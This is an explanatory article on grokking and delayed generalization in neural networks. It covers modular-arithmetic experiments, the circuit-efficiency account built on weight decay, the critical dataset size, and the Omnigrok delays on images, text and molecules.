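# Delayed generalization beyond modular arithmetic and in large-scale pretraining

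## What delayed generalization is

In delayed generalization, a neural network fits its training examples early but does well on related examples outside the training set only much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described an extreme form of this in small networks that learned arithmetic tables, and named it grokking. Some papers date the discovery to 2021 because Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) presented an earlier version at a workshop. The result was odd because once a network has stopped improving on its training data, further training normally helps little and often does harm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, defines ordinary overfitting as training accuracy rising while accuracy on new examples falls.

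### The arithmetic tables

Modular arithmetic is arithmetic on a clock face. Modulo 5, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then wrap round, so 3 + 4 makes 7, which comes out as 2. The full addition table modulo 5 has 25 cells. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on 14 of them and keeps back the other 11:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | 0 |
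| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

The question marks are the unseen examples. The symbols 3 and 1 each appear in several training cells, but neither 3 + 1 nor 1 + 3 does. A network that has only memorized its 14 training answers has to guess on such cells and will be right about one time in five, while a network that has learned the clock rule will answer 4 for 3 + 1. (The cell for 0 + 1 is easier because 1 + 0 is among the training cells, so a network that ignores the order of the two numbers can give the same answer.) Power and colleagues gave each number its own arbitrary symbol, so the network receives nothing it could recognize as a number, and the task resembles a Sudoku in an unknown alphabet.

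The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used half of the 9,312 equations for division modulo 97 as training data. Random guessing would get about one equation in 97 right.

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, a rule called the optimizer takes a batch of training examples, measures the error in the network's output, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The error measure is called the loss. The network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss on an example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right one. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was a half, 0.01 if it was 99 percent,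 and 13.8 if it was one in a million. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the network gave the right answer the highest probability, so it can stay at 100 percent while the loss keeps falling. Training accuracy is measured on the training set. Held-out accuracy, which many papers call validation or test accuracy, is measured on examples that never influence the weights.

In the division run, training accuracy was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and approached the same level only near step 1,000,000. These experiments usually used batches of 512 equations, or about nine steps per epoch, so by then the network would have gone over the same 4,656 equations about 110,000 times. Held-out loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it fell, because the network put more and more probability on wrong answers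 while its held-out accuracy barely moved.

The length of the delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network trains on. Power and colleagues measured this on a table for combining permutations of five objects. When they trained on 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent, while the time to fit the training cells stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With a larger share of the table, the two curves ran close together. One of their formulas, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, did not generalize within the steps they allowed, even with 95 percent of the table used for training.

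### Stored answers and general procedures

The networks in these experiments were transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which here are the symbols of an equation and in a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the position of the equals sign can receive information about both operands. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the list at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing list at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, calls this arrangement the residual stream. The transformer of Power and colleagues had two layers and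 about 400,000 weights, not counting those that turn tokens into lists.

The weight norm measures the overall size of a network's weights, usually as the square root of the sum of their squares. Weight decay is a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. One common way to get it is to add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss on the training data + (α/2) × (weight norm)²

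Here α sets how strongly the weights are pulled towards zero. At the settings Power and colleagues used for most runs, each step takes a tenth of a percent off every weight. With no other updates, a weight would lose nearly two thirds of its size in a thousand steps. On the permutation table, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other interventions they tried. For the division run, however, they switched weight decay off and raised the limit to a million steps to show how late generalization can begin. Any account of grokking that rests on weight decay therefore has to explain why grokking occurred without it in the most famous example.

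A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it more formally as a set of the network's components together with the flow of information between them. Two different circuits could produce the 14 training answers in the toy table. A memorizing circuit stores them one by one. A generalizing circuit could place the numbers 0 to 4 at equal intervals around a circle and add by turning. To add 3 and 4, it would make three fifths of a turn and then four fifths, ending two fifths past the starting point, at 2. The same procedure fills every cell, including the ones with question marks.

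Real networks can learn this rotation method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analyzed a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly but generalized only after about 10,000 epochs. Its weights turned each input into the sines and cosines of angles, combined these using trigonometric identities into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, and gave the highest score to the answer at that angle. The network did this at five frequencies at once. Deleting those frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while deleting the rest slightly improved it, which is good evidence that the network relied on the rotation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose that training moves from the memorizing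 circuit to the generalizing one because weight decay favors the circuit that produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

A network can fit its training data with a circuit that stores the answers or with one that applies a general procedure. Power and colleagues replaced the answers to as many as 3,000 training equations with random ones, and their networks still reached 100 percent training accuracy at about the same point in training, so they had the capacity to memorize arbitrary answers. If training only stores answers, a good fit is little evidence of accuracy on new cases, and further training is wasted. Further training is useful, however, if it tends to replace stored answers with a general procedure, even though the training loss does not reveal the improvement. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) raises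 the same question about large language models, which might appear to understand text when they are repeating what they memorized. Developers now change the mixture of data partway through training a language model, and *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they could time the change better if they knew when an ability had begun to generalize.

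### Three conditions for grokking

Grokking in the strict sense requires all of the following:

1. Performance on the training examples saturates, meaning that it stops improving appreciably.
2. Performance on held-out examples of the same task stays near chance.
3. Held-out performance rises much later.

The division run meets all three conditions. Delayed generalization is the broader term for any lag between fitting some data and doing well on related unseen data, whether or not these conditions hold.

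Later papers often use looser criteria for grokking. Most commonly, they measure the time between two accuracy milestones. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which relates the delay to network size, counts the epochs between 99 percent training accuracy and 98 percent held-out accuracy, and treats any positive number as grokking. This measure is convenient, but it drops the requirement that held-out performance stay near chance. A network would qualify even if its held-out accuracy rose to 90 percent alongside its training accuracy and then took a long time to gain the last few points.

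Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network on a fifth of the addition table modulo 97. Training accuracy reached 100 percent at step 1,000, and held-out accuracy passed 99 percent at step 33,000. In between, they report that held-out accuracy stayed near chance, at about 19.9 percent, but chance on this task is about 1 percent. The likely explanation is the same as in the toy table. The network summed the representations of the two numbers before doing anything else, so it could not distinguish 3 + 1 from 1 + 3. About a fifth of the held-out cells had their mirror image in the training set, and a network that had only memorized answers would get those cells right and guess at the others. If so, the run satisfies the near-chance condition for the held-out cells whose mirror image was not in the training set.

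The same experiments show that the effect can be unreliable. Of five such networks that differed only in their random starting point, four generalized, one as late as step 212,000, and the fifth had not done so by step 400,000. Pearce and colleagues report that grokking disappears when the network's size, the weight decay or the amount of data is not right.

Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, use a looser definition of grokking. They found delays in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. They require only a non-trivial gap between reaching low training error and reaching similarly low held-out error. They consider it unclear whether the definition should include a sudden jump, and they accept gradual rises in accuracy, including some that stop short of 100 percent. Their cases are clearly delayed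 generalization, but whether each is grokking in the strict sense depends on held-out accuracy during the delay. For linear regression, they describe that accuracy only as significantly worse than training accuracy.

Meeting all three conditions does not establish the cause of the delay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) points out that fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high accuracy on new cases are separate events. The delays between these events can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

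### How pretraining differs

Pretraining is the long first stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking there and concluded that the definition had to change to fit the setting. The differences from the arithmetic tables are these:

- A language model goes through its text about once, where the division run went over its equations some hundred thousand times. A low loss on a passage therefore usually cannot come from rereading it. Li and colleagues note that the loss may even level off on text the model has not reached yet. They still call such text memorized, though they concede that earlier studies might have counted the same success as generalization.
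- The text comes from many sources and contains duplicates, errors and uneven coverage. The loss on different parts of it can level off at different times, which leaves no single moment of training saturation from which to measure a delay.
- There is no held-out set from the same task. An experimenter can split an arithmetic table in two, but a language model trains on next-token prediction, while the abilities that interest researchers, such as grammar or arithmetic, have no table of examples to split. Muckatira and colleagues build a substitute. They sort the items of a grammar test by whether the key phrase appears word for word in the training text. As they acknowledge, a model may still have met the grammatical rule in other sentences, so their "unexposed" items are unseen in a weaker sense than the question marks in the toy table.
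- Researchers usually judge the model on downstream benchmarks, separate tests of skills such as mathematics or programming, and often give it some further training in following instructions before they do. A gap between the training loss and a benchmark score compares two different tasks on two different scales. Benchmarks that mark each answer right or wrong add a difficulty of their own, since a smooth improvement underneath can show up as a jump once it crosses the threshold for a correct answer. *From Approximation to Emergence* advises checking, in such cases, whether the internal mechanism changed at all.

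## Why weight decay can replace a memorized solution with a general one

Once a network answers every training example correctly, its loss is small but not zero, and training keeps changing its weights. The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Varma and colleagues begin their account by proving that if the right answer already has the highest logit on every training example, multiplying all the logits by the same number above one lowers the loss, because it makes every right answer more probable. Larger weights usually produce larger logits, so reducing the loss tends to increase the weights while weight decay shrinks them, and training settles where the two effects balance.

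Their explanation of grokking has three ingredients:

1. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit both fit the training data, but only the generalizing circuit gives right answers on unseen examples.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same training loss with a smaller weight norm.
3. The generalizing circuit develops more slowly.

The network therefore memorizes first. Once its training answers are right, it can still lower its total loss by building up the generalizing circuit and shrinking the memorizing one.

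### Circuit efficiency and the penalty on weights

A circuit is more efficient if it produces more confident outputs for the same weight norm. To compare two circuits, Varma and colleagues scale both until their logits have the same average size, then compare the resulting weight norms, P. The circuit with the lower P is more efficient. They avoid using logit size divided by norm, because that ratio changes as a circuit is scaled.

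Now suppose that the network's logits are the sum of what the two circuits produce, each multiplied by a strength w. The total loss is

total loss = loss on the training data + (α/2) × [(w_mem^(1/κ) × P_mem)² + (w_gen^(1/κ) × P_gen)²]

As before, α is the strength of weight decay. The exponent κ reflects the depth of the network. In a plain network of κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ, so a circuit w times as strong needs weights only w^(1/κ) times as large.

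Both circuits produce the same logits on the training examples, so the training loss depends only on the sum of w_mem and w_gen. Moving strength from one circuit to the other therefore changes only the weight decay penalty.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers, using κ = 1, α = 0.001, P_mem = 2, P_gen = 1, 113 possible answers and a total strength of 10. On an unseen example, the generalizing circuit adds its strength to the logit of the right answer, and the memorizing circuit adds its strength to the logit of a wrong answer.

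| Memorizing strength | Generalizing strength | Loss on training data | Penalty | Probability of the right answer on an unseen example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.200 | 0.00005 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.130 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.995 |

The training loss stays constant throughout the table. By the second row the penalty has fallen by a third, but the network would still get unseen examples wrong because the memorizing circuit is stronger than the generalizing one. Held-out accuracy changes only around the middle of the table, where the generalizing circuit becomes stronger. A steady shift from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one can therefore produce a flat training curve and a late, abrupt rise in held-out accuracy.

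The penalty is lowest when the memorizing circuit keeps a little strength, because the penalty grows with the square of the strength and a small contribution adds almost nothing to it. Varma and colleagues prove more generally that if κ is below 2, the best split gives each circuit a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)), so the less efficient circuit shrinks but does not disappear. If κ is 2 or more, only the most efficient circuit remains. The proof assumes that the circuits produce identical logits on the training data, which is only approximately true in a real network.

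The penalty explains the direction of the change but not the delay, which comes from the third ingredient. Varma and colleagues checked that the three ingredients are enough with a simulation in which each circuit is a fixed lookup table and training adjusts only its strength. Each strength is the product of two numbers, and the speed at which one number grows depends on the size of the other, so a circuit that starts small grows slowly. They set P_mem to 2, P_gen to 1 and κ to 1.2, and started the larger of the two numbers at 1 for the memorizing circuit and 0.005 for the generalizing one. The generalizing circuit did not grow appreciably until about step 2,500. It then displaced the memorizing circuit, and the total norm fell. By the theorem, the final strengths at these settings are eight to one in favor of the generalizing circuit.

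They also removed the ingredients one at a time. Raising P_gen to 4 made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, and the held-out loss stayed high throughout. With equal starting values, the held-out loss fell along with the training loss, without a delay. The simulation confirms the argument's logic, but it cannot show that real networks contain two such circuits, because the experimenters built both into the simulation.

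### The critical dataset size

To argue that the generalizing circuit is more efficient, Varma and colleagues consider what happens when the training set gains one example. On average, the network trained on the larger set cannot be more efficient than the one trained on the smaller set, because it would then have been the better solution for the smaller set too. The old network can stay as it is if it already answers the new example correctly, but otherwise it needs extra weight to fit it. A generalizing circuit answers every new example correctly, so the weight it needs stays constant as the training set grows, while a memorizing circuit gets nearly every new example wrong and needs more and more weight.

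With very few examples memorizing should be cheaper, and with enough of them the general rule should be. The critical dataset size, D_crit, is the point where the two costs meet:

P_mem(D_crit) = P_gen

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each stored example adds 0.5 to the memorizing circuit's squared norm, and that the generalizing circuit has a squared norm of 400 whatever the amount of data. The two squared norms are equal at 800 examples. With 400 examples, the memorizing circuit's squared norm is 200, half that of the generalizing circuit. With 3,200, it is 1,600, so the norms are 40 and 20, the two-to-one ratio used in the table above. The argument still works if the memorizing circuit's squared norm doesn't grow linearly with the number of examples, as long as it grows.

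The strength of weight decay, α, does not appear in the equation. The account therefore predicts that stronger decay can change how long generalization takes but not how much data it needs. It also allows for tasks that a network never groks, because the critical size may exceed the total number of possible examples.

Varma and colleagues list among their open puzzles why generalizing circuits develop more slowly and why the delay grows so steeply as the dataset shrinks. The third ingredient is thus an observation about these tasks that the theory does not derive.

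### Tests on trained networks

Varma and colleagues trained separate networks to isolate the memorizing and generalizing circuits and measure the weight norm each requires. For memorization, they trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 with random answers, which leave no rule to find, and attributed the whole weight norm to memorizing. For the generalizing circuit, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the output came from the rotation method. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting point. In the networks with random answers, a logit of a given size required a larger norm as the dataset grew, while in the rotation networks it required the same norm at every dataset size.

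That is what the theory predicts, though the runs varied widely with the starting point, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones. The test also uses random answers in place of real ones. A circuit that memorizes real sums can save weight by storing 3 + 1 and 1 + 3 as one item, so memorizing may take less weight in an ordinary run than in the test.

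Ungrokking is a more demanding test of the theory because nobody had reported it before. If a network has learned the general rule and then continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorizing those examples takes a smaller weight norm than using the rule, so the network should lose the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they got every sum right, then continued training them on small subsets. As the subset size decreased across a narrow range, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from near-perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as the equation for D_crit implies. They got the same result on many of the other modular and permutation tasks they tried.

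This is the best evidence for the account. Every example in the smaller set is consistent with the rule, so nothing in the data forces the network to abandon it. If networks only needed a long time to find the rule, that would not explain why they lose it again. However, efficiency does not explain every such loss. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports one on an unchanged dataset, without weight decay.

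If the two circuits are about equally efficient, the network might end up with a mixture of both and reach only middling accuracy on unseen examples. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking. They looked for it in 200 runs, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six runs ended that way. One finished at 83 percent. Another run rose to about 55 percent after eight million epochs, stayed there for ten million more, and then reached 100 percent. Semi-grokking supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does, because the theory allows it but doesn't require it. One circuit would have taken over completely if κ were 2 or more.

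The critical size also differed between the two sets of runs. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70 percent accuracy with roughly 2,000 sums, while networks that had already learned the rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical dataset size is an oversimplification, because a network's starting point affects which circuits it learns.

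### The general circuit forms before accuracy jumps

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies a trained network's rotation method used, so they devised two measurements to track how its circuits changed during training. The restricted loss keeps only those frequencies in the output to show how well the rotation method works alone. The excluded loss removes them and measures the error on the training examples, which shows how well the network could still do by memorization.

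Training fell into three phases:

| Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorization | falls | high | high | falls | no change highlighted |
| 1,400 to 9,400: circuit formation | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises | falls |
| 9,400 to 14,000: cleanup | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off | falls sharply |

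For some 8,000 epochs, the rotation circuit was taking over, but the ordinary curves showed no sign of it. This corresponds to the upper rows of the invented table, where the generalizing circuit is present but too weak to determine the answer. Accuracy jumped during cleanup, when the remains of the memorized solution disappeared.

Varma and colleagues saw a similar order of events in a run they picked at random. Training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the weight norm peaked. The rotation circuit's logit had overtaken the memorizing circuit's by step 1,500, but the held-out loss did not begin to fall until step 3,500. They counted everything outside the rotation method as memorization, and they warn that this measure tends to overstate the generalizing circuit.

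Both analyses depend on knowing the final algorithm. Nanda and colleagues could not use their measurements to predict when a network would generalize, and the measurements apply only to this task. Researchers looking for the same process in a language model have no equivalent of the rotation frequencies to track.

### Conditions the account needs

Circuit efficiency explains a delay only under the following conditions, some of which Varma and colleagues state as ingredients and others of which their argument relies on:

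1. **Two solutions.** The network can fit the training data either by memorizing or by a general rule.
2. **A gap between them.** No series of partly general circuits lies between the two. Otherwise, held-out performance would climb gradually.
3. **Enough data.** The training set is larger than the critical dataset size.
4. **Slow generalization.** The generalizing circuit develops more slowly than the memorizing one.
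5. **Moderate pressure towards small weights.** Weight decay, or something with the same effect, is strong enough to matter within the training time and weak enough for the network to memorize at all.
6. **Continued training.** Training goes on well past saturation, on data the network has already fitted.

Varma and colleagues themselves doubt that condition 2 holds outside arithmetic. Predicting text draws on spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect the circuits for these to differ widely in speed and efficiency. Efficiency is also harder to define for text prediction, because no single circuit fits the training data perfectly.

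Condition 4 can have different causes. Varma and colleagues suggest that very large starting weights slow generalization on tasks outside arithmetic because weight decay needs time to shrink them.

Condition 5 has direct counterexamples. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks learning modular arithmetic generalized late without weight decay while their weight norm kept rising. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete for such cases. They speculate that gradient descent also tends to strengthen the generalizing circuit, and that the speed of the transition depends on both this tendency and weight decay. That would explain why the delay grows as weight decay weakens but stays finite at zero. They did not test this idea.

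### How sensitive the effect is

Experiments published in 2026 show that the moderate range in condition 5 can be narrow. Manir and Rupa trained four-layer networks without attention on addition modulo 97, with three random starting points for each strength of weight decay and a limit of 400,000 steps:

| Weight decay | Networks that generalized | Mean delay after fitting the training data (steps) |
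|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within the limit |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data |

Doubling the best value prevented learning altogether. If α is large enough, any circuit that fits the data adds more to the penalty than it removes from the loss, so near-zero weights become the best solution. At weak decay values, three networks memorized and never generalized, but the trend in the delays suggests that they might have generalized with more training. Transformers in the same study, trained with a different optimizer, worked at any decay from 0.1 to 5.0 and failed at 0.01. Optimizers apply weight decay in different ways, so a value that works with one may not work with another.

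*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) also reports that weaker weight decay delayed generalization. Its transformers, which learned modular addition and multiplication together, generalized after about 13,000 steps at a decay of 1.0 and about 98,000 at 0.1. None of the three networks trained without decay generalized.

Some failures that look like effects of architecture may come from weight decay that is too strong. Manir and Rupa found that all five of their four-layer networks failed to generalize, while their two-layer networks mostly succeeded. They concluded that deeper networks need shortcut connections between layers to keep training stable. But wider four-layer networks without these connections generalized in all five runs with a quarter of the weight decay. The original four-layer networks never fitted the training data, which suggests that the decay was too strong for them.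 Depth may still matter, since eight-layer networks with shortcut connections generalized in only three of five runs.

The same study gives some evidence that the weight norm itself matters. Manir and Rupa compared two networks with different activation functions, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer. Both generalized at almost the same average weight size, although one took about seven times as long to get there. However, they ran each network only once, and the two runs used different weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) likewise reports that the norm at generalization was constant to within a few percent when the settings stayed fixed. But it rose from about 49 to 63 as weight decay fell from 3 to 0.3, so there is no universal norm at which networks generalize.

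Rounding differences can decide whether a single run groks. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10, using 80 percent of the table, and counted a run as grokking if held-out accuracy reached 70 percent. The experiment included 300 pairs of runs with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. One run in each pair used one processor thread and the other used four, which changes the order of additions and hence the rounding. The outcome differed in 49 pairs, although the overall success rate was similar, with 74 successes on one thread and 81 on four. Showing that a setting causes or prevents grokking therefore takes many runs, and a comparison between two single networks provides very little evidence.

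In the same study, the share of successful runs was 20 percent with no weight decay, 27 percent at 0.01, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Some of these rates come from only ten runs. A run could also count as successful without grokking in the strict sense. In the successful runs at a decay of 0.1, training accuracy was ahead of held-out accuracy only briefly, and both losses stayed near the level of guessing before they fell. The experiment shows how often a tiny network learned the rule, but it gives little evidence of how long the network kept a memorized solution first.

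Ootani also found sharp thresholds in the amount of data. For the formula ab + cd modulo 10, none of five networks generalized with 10 percent of the table, three did with 20 percent, and all five did with 40 percent. With modulus 7, all three networks generalized with 10 percent. This fits the idea of a critical dataset size, but each network trained for a fixed number of epochs, so these runs cannot show whether those that failed had too little data ever to generalize or only needed more training.

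In a follow-up, *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) compared transformers of about 12,000, one million and 50 million weights on the same tables, with predictions fixed in advance. At a weight decay of 0.01, 10 of 12 runs succeeded in the smallest network, 8 of 12 in the middle one and 1 of 12 in the largest. At 0.1 and 0.3, every run succeeded at every size. Ootani had predicted that success would peak at an intermediate decay, as in the first study, and reports that this prediction failed even for the smallest network. However, the new runs stopped at 0.3, so they did not test 1.0, the value at which learning had collapsed in the first study. They also started from random weights, whereas the first study used a network already trained on a little text. The largest network's low success rate at weak decay may again reflect the limit of 15,000 epochs, since Ootani notes that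 weaker decay slows the whole process.

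## Inducing the delay on images, text and molecules

If networks generalize late on arithmetic because weight decay takes time to shrink weights that are too large, then starting with oversized weights should cause the same delay on ordinary data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced this delay in *Omnigrok* with handwritten digits, film reviews and small molecules. They multiplied the standard starting weights by factors from 3 to 100 and trained on a small part of each dataset. Networks with standard starting weights showed no delay.

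### Training loss and test loss at a fixed norm

Varma and colleagues compare the norms that two circuits need, while Liu and colleagues study the norm of the whole network, w. Liu and colleagues hold w fixed by rescaling the weights after every training step, train until the loss settles, and record the training and test losses. They repeat this for other values of w to see how well a network can do at each one.

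On a small dataset, training loss plotted against the weight norm w is L-shaped. When w is very small, the network cannot fit the examples, and beyond a certain norm the loss is close to zero. Test loss is U-shaped. It is high at small norms for the same reason, lowest near some norm w_c, and high again at large norms, where many solutions fit the training examples but few of them work on new ones. Liu and colleagues call the region around w_c the Goldilocks zone, a term from earlier work on loss surfaces.

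A network with a starting norm w₀ far above w_c begins on the flat part of the L. It fits the training data almost immediately with a solution close to its starting point, and after that the gradient of the training loss is close to zero. Weight decay still shrinks the weights, slowly moving the network along the flat part until it reaches w_c, where the test loss is low. A network that starts at or a little below w_c generalizes quickly.

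They tried this first on a toy problem, in which one small network learned to imitate another from 100 examples. When the weights started at twice their standard size, the network never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized much sooner with a decay of 1. When the weights started at half their standard size, it generalized quickly whatever the decay.

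### How long the wait lasts

The picture gives a formula for the delay. Suppose that the training loss has stopped pushing on the weights, and that the optimizer applies weight decay to them directly, as the widely used AdamW does. Each step then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, which scales the optimizer's steps, and λ is the strength of weight decay (the α of the penalty formula). After t steps the norm is

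w(t) = w₀ (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ w₀ e^(−ηλt)

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηλ)

With a starting norm eight times w_c, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, each step removes one part in 100,000 of every weight. Since ln 8 is about 2.08, the predicted delay is about 208,000 steps. Ten times the decay would cut this to 20,800. Doubling the starting norm would add only about 69,000 steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the norm. With no decay, the formula gives an infinite delay.

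In the toy problem, the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, while the time to generalize was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts. Liu and colleagues found the same proportionality in a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, across about two orders of magnitude of weight decay. On images of digits, it held for weight decays between roughly 0.1 and 1.0. At weaker decay, the image network generalized sooner than predicted, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the training process somewhat favors solutions that generalize.

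Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, start the clock when the network has memorized its training data. Their law is

delay = Θ( (1/γ) × ln(w_mem² / w_post²) )

Here w_mem is the norm at memorization, w_post is the norm after generalization, γ is the rate at which the squared norm shrinks per step, and Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". They prove upper and lower bounds of this form under simplifying assumptions, including that the network behaves almost linearly near a solution. On arithmetic, the norm grows while the network memorizes, so it matters that w_mem is measured at memorization.

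The new law matches the old formula exactly if γ is 2ηλ, because squaring the norms doubles the logarithm but decay also shrinks a squared norm twice as fast. Truong and colleagues instead take ηλ as the baseline. In their main experiment, ηλ was 0.001 and they measured γ at about 0.0014, an excess they attribute to AdamW. The correct baseline is 0.002, so the norm shrank more slowly than it would have under decay alone. One plausible reason is that the training loss counteracted the decay whenever the shrinking began to worsen the fit.

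They also trained transformers on addition with seven different moduli, seven runs for each. Three of the seven show the pattern:

| Modulus | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm after generalization | Predicted delay (steps) | Measured delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 5,366 | 188 | 1,679 | 2,086 |
| 97 | 4,297 | 307 | 1,322 | 950 |
| 127 | 3,207 | 428 | 1,004 | 585 |

The predictions they list match the formula of Liu and colleagues to within half a percent when time is measured from memorization. The predictions rank the seven moduli correctly by delay, except for 97 and 101, whose delays are nearly equal, and correlate with the measured delays at 0.91 across the 49 runs. They are less accurate about the size of the delay, which they underestimate by a fifth at modulus 53 and overestimate by about 70 percent at 127. In 60 further runs that differed only in their random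 starting point, the average error was 35 percent, and 57 of the 60 predictions were too long.

Truong and colleagues also prove that, under weight decay, this kind of delay can occur only if the memorized solution has a larger norm than the one that generalizes. They tested this on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether an odd number of three particular inputs are on. In all 15 runs, the network learned the training and held-out examples together, and its norm was larger at the end than at memorization. This agrees with the theorem. However, all 293 of their runs used modular arithmetic or parity, so the law remains untested on images and text.

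It is less clear whether w_c is a threshold that a network must reach. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* held the norm at chosen multiples of the value at which the network usually generalizes. No single value decided whether the network generalized, but the norm changed how long it took. The flat part of the L is therefore better understood as a region where the network learns the general rule slowly. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion to the delay-law paper, compared 30 runs while controlling for the norm. It reports that the concentration of the network's internal representations into a few directions predicted generalization better than the norm did.

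In a LessWrong discussion, *paper summary omnigrok grokking beyond algorithmic data*, a commenter objected to treating the norm as fundamental. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the norm but leaves every output the same. Another commenter replied that the norm can still matter if the best available network differs from one norm to the next. The reply seems right, because weight decay removes norm that the network gains by such rescaling. Still, a norm has little meaning apart from the network and the training method that produced it.

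### Delays on digits, reviews and molecules

Liu and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training: they cut down the training set and enlarged the starting weights.

| Data | Network | Training examples | Starting weights (× standard) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, squared-error loss | three-layer MLP, 200 units wide | 1,000 | enlarged; 9 in the tests of weight decay | quick fit; test accuracy rose much later |
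| MNIST digits, the usual classification loss | three-layer MLP | 200 | 100 | test accuracy stuck at 30–40%, then rose to about 75% |
| IMDb film reviews | two-layer LSTM | 1,000 | 6 | fit within about 100 steps; test performance began to improve around step 1,000 |
| QM9 molecules | graph network with two convolutional layers | 200 | 3 | test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000 |

The first experiment used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network was trained to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others, with squared error as the loss. Liu and colleagues consider the resulting curve just like the original one for arithmetic. After a reviewer suspected that the unusual loss had caused the delay, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the loss that classifiers normally use. They needed far larger starting weights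 and even fewer images to get a delay. During that delay, test accuracy was 30 to 40 percent, compared with 10 percent for chance, so the run fails the near-chance condition. They still think it fair to call the run grokking, since accuracy improved late after a plateau. The run certainly shows delayed generalization, though its final accuracy of 75 percent is modest for MNIST.

*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) repeated the version with the usual loss, again using only 200 images and weights 100 times the standard size. The late improvement came entirely from the falling weight norm. The delay was more visible with squared error, so the choice of loss affects how visible the delay is, even if it does not create it.

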